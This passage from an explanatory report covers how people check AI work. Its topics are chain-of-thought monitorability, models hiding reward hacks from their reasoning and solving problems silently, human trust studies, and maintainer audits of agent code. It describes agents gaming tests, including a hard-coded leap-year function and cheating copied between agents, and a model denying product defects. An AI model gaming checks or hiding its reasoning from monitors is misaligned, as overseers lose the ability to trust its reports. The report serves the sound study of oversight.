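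Outcome rewards can still make the reasoning more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training on checkable answers raised monitorability even though the training didn't reward it. The gains were negligible when the training problems were very hard, and monitorability was consistently lower on harder test problems. Chen and colleagues likewise found that outcome training raised the mention rate only up to a point.

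Developers can also reward or penalise the reasoning itself, for instance to keep it short, because long reasoning costs more to generate. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026), OpenAI repeated its commitment not to put training pressure directly on the reasoning of its frontier models.

### Reasoning that training has graded

Penalising unwanted content in a model's reasoning can remove that content without stopping the unwanted behaviour. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that experiments have produced conflicting results about when this happens.

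Google measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The share of reward hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

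These rates affect how much a reader can infer from reasoning that mentions no hack. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are reward hacks and its reasoning never mentions a hack that didn't happen. If 11.2% of hacks go unmentioned, a program whose reasoning mentions no hack has a 4.6% chance of being a hack. If 36.4% go unmentioned, the chance is 13.5%. The reasoning could be identical in both cases, so a reader who doesn't know how the developer trained the model can't tell which figure applies.

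Reasoning that was graded in training is therefore weaker evidence of what a model did. It loses much less value as an argument, because the shop can check an argument about the tariff however the agent was trained. Grading steps for validity also makes valid steps more likely, so a tidy derivation from such a model is poor evidence that it reached its answer that way.

### Two proxies for how informative the text will be

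At the end of 2025, the outlook for reading models' reasoning was fairly good. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes it as potentially far more effective for finding misbehaviour than looking at actions and outputs alone. The company has since studied what could change this, in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November. The study uses two indirect measures:

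- how much a model can do without written reasoning
- how far it can shape its written reasoning on request, which researchers call controllability

A model's visible reasoning may lack the steps that mattered if the model can solve the problem without writing them out. It may also reflect what someone asked for instead of how the model worked, if the model can control what it writes there. OpenAI calls the measures of these two abilities imperfect because neither directly tests whether a reader can tell what a model did.

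The first measure rose as base models, meaning models fresh from their initial training on large amounts of text, got better at predicting text. Researchers measure this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. This is awkward for developers, because lower perplexity is one of their main goals.

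Some architectural changes had the same effect. A looped design, which GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses, runs the text through the same layers repeatedly. This raises the limit Korbak and colleagues described on how many reasoning steps a model can take without writing them out.

Reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI concluded from the two measures together that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

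### Why OpenAI was more optimistic in March

OpenAI's March study had measured only controllability. It tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a particular word. Compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. The conference paper on this work, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gives the example of a genetics problem to be solved without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of this kind only 5% of the time.

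The March study also found that controllability fell with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning, while the November study found that reinforcement learning can raise it. The results may be compatible, because the effect could well vary with model size and the kind of training. The clearest evidence in March came from a single open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, whose controllability score fell more than tenfold during training on mathematics.

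The 13 models also did not represent the whole field. In October, Cheng wrote that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher controllability than any current model, which nobody knew when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

Controllability is the less pressing problem for a shop that simply orders a program, because it concerns what a model can do when asked to change its reasoning, and the shop hasn't asked for that. How much a model can do without writing out its reasoning matters even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

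### The British measurements

On 2 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

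The largest change is in silent problem-solving. According to the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had managed only problems estimated to take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to sustain this over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

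For the postage program, this means the shop can rely on less of the visible reasoning. Combining a weight band, a zone and a surcharge takes a student a minute or two, so a model like Astra could probably do it without writing anything. Missing steps therefore no longer suggest that the agent skipped the calculation, and any steps it does write may not be the calculation that set the price.

The 40-minute figure is a limit on mathematical ability, and a model allowed to write may still write down its steps. Many of the models in the hint experiments showed working they didn't need. But *Astra is hard to monitor* gives more direct evidence of a decline. It quotes OpenAI's system card for the model, which reports that its reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

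### Rewarding reasoning for the information it carries

The decline may be partly reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewards a model's reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With H for entropy, X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning and O for the output:

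I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

Suppose an agent responding to the shop's request writes a real pricing program half the time and a table of the 40 expected prices the other half. Before seeing the reasoning, a reader has one bit of uncertainty about which it will write, the same as for a coin toss. The mutual information between the reasoning and the kind of program is one bit if the reasoning always reveals the kind, about 0.53 bits if it points to the right kind 90% of the time, and zero if the agent writes the same general remarks in both cases.

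To turn this into a reward, Anwar and colleagues have the model answer the same prompt several times. They then compare each output's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after all the reasoning texts, including its own. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three, the average is 0.3 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98, before an adjustment for length. If every text makes the output equally probable, the reward is zero.

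The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises the model when a given text starts leading to different outputs, so the model loses reward if it gives familiar words a private meaning. The reward for reasoning depends on how well it predicts the program that follows, not on how acceptable it looks. A plan to copy the expected prices therefore gets the same reward as an equally predictive plan to follow the tariff.

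Anwar and colleagues tried this on two models whose reasoning they had first made uninformative. One wrote programs and often passed the visible tests by reward hacking. The other replied to customers and often denied that a product had a defect. A separate language model tried to catch the misconduct by reading only the reasoning.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that were reward hacks | 86.3% | 26.6% |
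| Hacks caught from the reasoning | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other programs wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Defects falsely denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| False denials caught from the reasoning | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Both models behaved better, although conduct was not part of the reward. The programming model improved mainly because its reasoning shifted to a kind that already led to correct code before the extra training. Someone reading its reasoning would still miss most of the remaining hacks.

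A third experiment used gpt-oss-120b after training had shortened its reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, a judge's score for coverage and legibility had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered only 42% of the loss on a set of exam questions and 24% on competition mathematics. The paper's claim that the method restores most or all of the lost monitorability is therefore too strong for those two sets.

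The method also helped a small model whose reasoning had not been degraded. Two language models read part of its reasoning on harmful requests and predicted whether its response would be safe. With safe and unsafe responses weighted equally, their accuracy rose by 3 to 11 percentage points, to between 66% and 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. In tests with other models, slightly more responses contained a step that changed the probability of the final answer, but the differences were within the margin of error and the reasoning had also become longer.

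*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three other training methods and also found general improvements, though its two measures sometimes gave conflicting results on individual tasks. Nobody has yet shown that such gains carry over to failures that arise naturally in the strongest agents, or that they last through further training.

High mutual information also doesn't make reasoning faithful, since a text can include the answer and leave out the hint, like the argument about fish. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. The reward also depends on differences between attempts at the same prompt. If the postage agent used last year's tariff in every attempt, mentioning the tariff would do little to distinguish one program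 from another, so the training would do little to encourage mentioning it.

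## Experiments on people: does seeing the reasoning help them judge?

Even informative reasoning is useful only if reading it helps people make better decisions about which work to accept. Researchers can test this by showing people AI answers with and without the reasoning, then counting how many right answers they accept and how many wrong ones they catch. They need both counts because reasoning that only makes people more trusting will lead them to accept more right answers but catch fewer wrong ones.

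### Exam problems that readers couldn't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran the most direct test. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Most participants could follow a solution but not find one themselves. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four problems correctly and four incorrectly, and participants had to judge which answers were right. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, so accepting every answer reduced their earnings.

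The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A second model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered. The summaries resemble those that customers of the large commercial models see.

Because half of the answers were wrong, a group's accuracy is the average of the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it caught. The second share therefore follows from the other two figures:

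wrong answers caught = 2 × accuracy − right answers accepted

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 47% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | 45% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 48% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 75.0% | 42% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

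People who saw the full reasoning judged more accurately, but only because they accepted more of the right answers. They caught about as many wrong answers as people who saw no reasoning. (A separate breakdown in the paper gives slightly different figures and puts both groups at 46%.)

If the reasoning had only been persuasive, people should have accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. The full reasoning hardly increased acceptance of wrong answers, so it probably gave readers some real information. They may have recognised some sound derivations without being able to find the errors in unsound ones. The one-sided argument looks more like plain persuasion, since people who read it accepted more right and wrong answers alike.

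A person who judges an answer by reading the reasoning is also an imperfect check, with a miss rate of about 55% here. Suppose someone equally good at judging programs looked at the postage program, which had a 0.70 chance of being right before any test. Their acceptance would raise that chance to 0.76 if they had read the reasoning, or to 0.73 if they had seen only the program. Passing even the weaker version of the shop's 40 tests, with a miss rate of 0.6, raised it to 0.80.

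People can also have trouble catching wrong answers when they see no reasoning. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two candidate answers did much better on questions the model had answered correctly, but did not improve meaningfully on those it had got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

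### How the false-trust measure works

The last column of the table shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The paper's introduction says that reasoning and after-the-fact explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone, but in its figures, the group that saw only the answers had the highest false trust of the five. The abstract also says that reasoning raises acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, which the figures don't support for the full reasoning.

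False trust can fall without people catching any more errors. Suppose each group judged 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers at the rates in the table. People who saw only the answers would accept 609 right and 533 wrong ones, so 47% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. People who saw the reasoning would accept 760 right and 552 wrong ones, or 42% wrong. The second group would accept 19 more wrong answers, but its false trust would be lower because it would also accept 151 more right ones.

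The measure is still useful for judging how much another person's approval is worth, but it depends on how often the AI is wrong. Someone who accepts everything would have a false trust of 50% in this experiment, and 10% with an AI that is wrong one time in ten.

The sample is too small to support most comparisons between the groups. Each group made about 200 judgments. Even if these were independent, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy would be about 10 percentage points, more than the 6.6 points that the reasoning seemed to add. The share of right answers accepted rose by 15 points, slightly more than its margin of about 13. The data are compatible with anything from a 16-point loss to a 12-point gain in wrong answers caught. The real margins are wider because each person made eight of the judgments. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests.

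### Arguments for and against

The group that saw arguments on both sides caught the most wrong answers, 53%. But it accepted fewer right answers than the group that saw the full reasoning, and the two groups were equally accurate overall. If the difference is real, showing both sides is better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. The share of wrong answers caught was only about 6 percentage points higher than in the group that saw the answer alone, well within the margin of error.

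The researchers produced these texts by giving a model the problem and the answer, and asking for up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. One problem was to evaluate an integral, and the AI's answer was correct. The case against it listed possible mistakes, such as treating an even function as odd or getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, but didn't show that the solution contained any of them. Readers can use such a list to decide where to look, but a model told to write objections will write them for good answers too, so their existence isn't evidence of an error.

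Participants also said whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the chains of thought, although the arguments came from a model that had played no part in producing the answer. When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted only 35.6% but judged 66.7% correctly, so feeling that they understood was a poor reason to accept an answer.

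### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

A recipient often knows things the AI doesn't. The shop's owner, for example, may know that the carrier introduced a new surcharge last week. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether reading the AI's reasoning makes people use such knowledge less.

The researchers asked 752 people to screen job candidates, who had ratings for education, experience and personality fit. A formula based on all three ratings determined who should be hired, and it gave personality fit the most weight. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw only education and experience. Participants saw the same two ratings for the first 20 candidates. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit and were told that the AI didn't have it. They decided on each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation and then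 decided again, earning money for every correct decision. Some participants saw no reasoning from the AI, some saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and some saw three.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

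People who saw reasoning agreed with the AI more often, even when they knew the AI lacked the most important rating. They also gained less accuracy from having that rating themselves. The long and short versions of the reasoning had about the same effect on agreement.

"Crowds out" is a strong term for this result, because people who saw reasoning still got most of the benefit of their extra information. Their gain may also have been smaller partly because reasoning had already slightly improved their accuracy when they and the AI had the same information, leaving less room for improvement. The rise in agreement is better established, because the sample was large and the researchers preregistered their plan.

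### Flaws planted in the reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied which flaws people notice in an AI's reasoning. They showed each of 800 people a picture with a short scenario, an AI's verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

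Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the texts with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound texts. Some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Missing steps were also the most common flaw when the researchers examined ordinary reasoning from six models, so people who rely on visible reasoning may often miss its most common flaw. The hint experiments add to this problem, since they show that models often leave out what influenced them.

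People who missed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 from people who had read sound reasoning. Those who noticed the error rated their trust at 1.99. People who agreed with the verdict also tended to report fewer errors. Agreement may have made them careless, but noticing an error could equally have made people disagree.

The researchers also varied the tone by using words like "possibly" in some texts and "definitely" in others. People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged texts and 40.5% of the confident ones. These figures seem to include texts without errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. The drop was largest, however, for texts with a missing step. Everyone in the experiment saw reasoning, so we can't tell from it whether people would have judged the verdicts better without any.

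### The cost of checking

Explanations help in some experiments and not in others. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer, for example by reducing the effort of checking it.

Their main example is a maze. If an AI reports that there is a way through, a person must either solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow it and confirm the answer in seconds. The check can't refute the answer, because another route may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall. The explanation also has to fit the question. If someone asks which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them hardly helps, but the shortest routes to all three would.

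On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. The route only has to be open, whether or not the AI found it by the method it describes. The same is true of any reasoning that a reader can check as an argument. For the postage program, the agent could list the weight band, zone and surcharge behind each of ten sample prices, and the owner could compare them with the carrier's tariff in a few minutes.

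Checking work also requires knowledge. Someone who doesn't know what counts as a valid path can't check a solution to a maze, and someone who has never learned calculus can't check a line of integration.

Fok and Weld compared their hypothesis with 29 earlier results, checking whether a person working with the AI did better than either the person or the AI alone. This happened in all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification. It happened in three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern fits their hypothesis well, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results.

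The newer experiments mostly fit the hypothesis. The high school graduates couldn't easily check a page of advanced mathematics, and the reasoning didn't help them catch errors. It did help them accept right answers, perhaps because the check worked in only one direction, as in the maze. A reader who follows a sound derivation has good grounds to accept it, but a reader who gets lost can't tell whether the derivation is wrong or just difficult. In the hiring task, the AI's reasoning couldn't help anyone check the effect of a rating it never mentioned. But neither study measured how hard the checking was, so these are explanations after the fact.

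### Experiments that change the task or the layout

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested people on two tasks with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. On visual pattern puzzles, adding a written explanation didn't significantly improve accuracy over the AI's answer alone. On logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, a model's explanation raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5% and the share of wrong AI answers that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. This is likely because readers can check a verbal argument against the words of the question more easily than they can compare a description of shapes with a picture.

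In a smaller experiment on the visual puzzles, people's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

The logic questions also raise a problem for the hypothesis. Explanations written by experts led to an accuracy of only 55.5%, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why they should be harder to check than a model's. These explanations came from an earlier experiment that Fok and Weld had listed among those where explanations did not allow verification. Without a way to measure in advance how much effort checking takes, people can disagree about what the hypothesis predicts. Each group also had only 20 people.

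Changing the layout of the reasoning while keeping its content is a more direct test. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to find errors in solutions to school maths problems. With ordinary text, participants detected 73.5% of errors and took 64.7 seconds per problem. With three interactive layouts, which had features such as colour-coded quantities and buttons for moving through the steps, they detected 80.6% to 85.6% and took 58 to 60 seconds. They found more errors in less time, as the hypothesis predicts. But nine in ten of the solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error, so assuming a solution was wrong would usually have been correct, and nobody judged the answers without seeing the reasoning.

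A better layout may also improve understanding without improving judgment. In *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 18 people read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about three puzzles, once as raw text and once in each of two interactive layouts that grouped and summarised the steps. People described the model's strategy better with the layouts, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of them to the raw text. But they were no better at judging whether the final answer was right: 17 judged correctly with the raw text, and 17 and 16 with the two layouts. The puzzles were too easy to show a difference. One asked how many clips someone sold in total after selling 48 in April and half as many in May, which a reader can work out in a few seconds without help.

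More structure can even make checking harder. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six reasoning formats with 50 people. The most popular format gave a plan and then carried it out. Readers located 57.1% of planted errors with that format, compared with 95.5% with plain step-by-step reasoning. They also wrongly reported an error in 19.2% of correct texts, compared with 7.7%. The gap in false alarms amounts to only about three people, but the gap in errors located is large. As with the chains of thought that people found helpful, their preferences were a poor guide to how well they judged.

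All of these tests concern whether an answer or a step is right. It is harder to tell from the reasoning text how the model produced its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which step in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority's choice was right only 42% of the time. This seriously limits what people can learn about a model's process by reading its chain of thought.

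### Would experts do better?

Most participants in these studies were not experts in what they were judging. The verification-cost hypothesis predicts that experts will benefit more from seeing the same reasoning, because they can check steps that a layperson has to take on trust. It also predicts that the reasoning will help little when an expert can quickly check the answer without it.

The exam study offers weak evidence that seeing the reasoning helps people more when they can't solve the problem themselves. Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they couldn't, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly without reasoning and 58.9% with it. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 80.0% correctly without reasoning and 63.6% with it. Few responses fall into this last category, so the drop may be due to chance,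 but there is no sign that reasoning helped people who already knew the answer.

Expertise could also change how persuasive the reasoning is. Chen, Gao and Liang suggest that experts may rely less on the AI because they are more confident in their own knowledge, or may rely on it more if its reasoning uses the authoritative language of their field. Their experiment can't settle which effect is stronger.

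Professional reviewers also work under different conditions. Participants in the exam study were expected to spend about 20 minutes on all eight problems and to work without outside tools. A software maintainer can run an AI's patch, and a mathematician can spend a day on one doubtful step. With more time and tools, reviewers may find even a flawed chain of thought useful as a list of things to check. The detection rates from these experiments therefore shouldn't be applied directly to expert review.

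The difficulty with missing steps is more likely to carry over, because a missing step leaves nothing to catch the reader's attention. Language models had the same weakness when Park and colleagues asked them to find the planted flaws. When the researchers gave a model a list of error types to look for instead of a general request, it detected 79% of missing steps, up from 31%, with no increase in false alarms. They didn't try this with people, but a reviewer could do something similar by writing down what a sound argument would need before reading the AI's version.

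Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation may not stop experts from disregarding what they know. Participants in the hiring study formed an opinion of every candidate first, and those who saw the AI's reasoning still agreed with its recommendations more often. An expert usually has more knowledge that the AI lacks, so loses more by deferring to it.

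## Audits of code: passing the tests and being acceptable

Software maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a project, can check AI work in ways that most people in those experiments couldn't. They know the code, and most projects have tests that run it automatically. Like the shop's 40 tests, these tests cover only the inputs that someone chose, and they don't measure anything that doesn't affect the result, such as whether another programmer could understand the code.

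SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks for coding agents, graded entirely by tests. Each task comes from a real open-source project. The agent gets the project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a patch, or set of changes to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the patch must pass two sets of tests the agent hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other already passes on the old code and should still pass with the patch, to show that it hasn't broken anything else the tests cover.

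Maintainers care about more than whether a patch passes the tests. When METR (2025) reviewed an agent's patches by hand, it looked for missing documentation, inadequate tests, formatting errors and poor code quality as well as failures to do the job. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The task was to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines the old way. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the printed text would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The benchmark counts this as a reason to refuse the patch.

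### Would the maintainers accept it?

In March 2026, METR compared test results with maintainers' judgments. It had four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. For the main comparison, METR used the reviews only of patches that had passed the tests and counted the rest as rejected.

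The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had really merged, meaning added to their code. They accepted only 68% of these. Reviewers this strict would also turn down some perfectly good AI patches, so METR divides the AI acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose that 58 of an agent's 100 patches pass the tests and the maintainers accept 23:

raw gap = 58 − 23 = 35 points

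adjusted acceptance = 23 / 0.68 = 34

adjusted gap = 58 − 34 = 24 points

These numbers are chosen to match METR's averages, a raw gap of 34.9 percentage points and an adjusted gap of 24.2. On these figures, the maintainers turned down about 60% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, or about 42% after the adjustment. METR describes the share as "roughly half".

The 68% baseline comes from so few patches that its margin of error is about 13 points either way, and METR's margins don't account for this uncertainty. If the true baseline were 55%, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. The gap is well established, but its size is uncertain. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

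Some of the rejections were for functional failures that the tests should have caught: the patch didn't solve the problem, or it broke other code. Others were for code quality, which the tests weren't designed to measure. For example, some code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more functional failures among its passing patches than its predecessor, while GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. The 24 points are therefore not the share of patches that don't work. Clumsy code might not matter to the postage shop if the prices are right, until somebody has to update it for a new tariff.

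METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

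Newer models do better on benchmarks that include maintainers' standards. In June 2026 the best score on the 100 hardest FrontierCode tasks was 34.3%. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% in October on a new version with larger tasks and stricter criteria. In Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the same model scored 67.3% on a test that also covers faults that would make a maintainer refuse a patch. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't acceptance rates, and neither benchmark repeats METR's comparison of tests and maintainers on the same patches. It is therefore unclear how far the gap between passing tests and being acceptable has closed.

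A maintainer's approval is an imperfect check too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 AI patches that maintainers had merged to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites one study in which 61.4% of agents' proposed changes had no record of human review, and another in which only 35.7% of rejected changes reflected a clear failure by the agent.

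### When tests reject correct work

Tests can also fail a patch that works. In its February 2026 article, OpenAI reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for things the description didn't specify.

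One task asked for a tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of value a variable holds. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. Another task described one fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model found hard, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. METR found fewer wrongful failures. Its maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a patch for only one issue. That sample was small and not random, but adjusting for it barely changed METR's results.

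OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests were so strict that they rejected correct patches, and others were too weak to catch incomplete ones.

Failing right programs affects a recipient differently from passing wrong ones. The postage calculation assumed that right programs always pass. Suppose instead that the tests fail 10% of right programs and, as before, pass 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 630 right ones and 60 wrong ones pass, so a program that passes has a 91% chance of being right, down from 92%. But 70 right programs now fail along with 240 wrong ones, so a program that fails has a 23% chance of being right, up from zero. Overly strict tests therefore make a pass only slightly less reliable,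 but a failure becomes a reason to examine the program further rather than proof that it is wrong.

### Code written for the test

Reward hacking can take very little code. Suppose the job is a function that tells whether a year is a leap year, and the tests are that 2000 and 2024 are leap years while 1900 and 2023 are not. This function passes all four:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
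```

Like the table of 40 postage prices, it contains only the answers to the tests, and it is wrong about 2028.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this habit passes between agents. Each programming problem came with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for instance by naming the tested input in its code.

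When GPT-5.6-luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling teams that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When the record showed agents that the system had let a teammate's cheat through, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

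An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record also cheated. This suggests that agents learned from the record how to cheat, as well as that cheating was allowed. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came before the system had accepted anything. In one experiment, the number of agents who cheated fell from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

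Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying hacks more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. The rates show that an agent's record from working alone may not predict its behavior once it can read other agents' code. They don't show how common cheating is in ordinary work, because the problems were impossible to solve honestly and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

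### Hidden tests and reading the code

Vaid advises marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which an agent can't tailor its code to. The leap-year function gives the wrong answer for 47 of the 200 years from 1900 to 2099. One hidden test on a random year from that range would catch the error 23.5% of the time, and ten such tests would catch it 93% of the time.

Reading the code would expose it immediately, and can also reveal missing cases that nobody thought to test. Lu and colleagues add a quick check on tests that the agent wrote itself, which is to run them on the old code, where they should fail. Tests that pass there can't show that the patch fixed anything. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests that came with 17 of 28 merged patches passed on the unfixed code. If a change is meant only to increase speed, a test of the program's results should pass on both the old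 and new code, but passing is not evidence that the program got faster.

Hidden tests still miss a lot. In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. A language model then searched for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the human fix. Excluding the patches for which it found such an input leaves only 58.2% of the tasks. The paper describes this as overturning 26.8% of the passing patches, but 26.8 is the drop in percentage points, which amounts to nearly a third of the passing patches.

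If the audit was right and every patch that failed the tests was wrong, the hidden tests had a miss rate of about 0.64. That is close to the 0.6 in the postage example, although the agent hadn't seen these tests. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because a patch can differ from the human fix without being wrong when the description doesn't fully specify the behaviour.

### Proof in place of sampling

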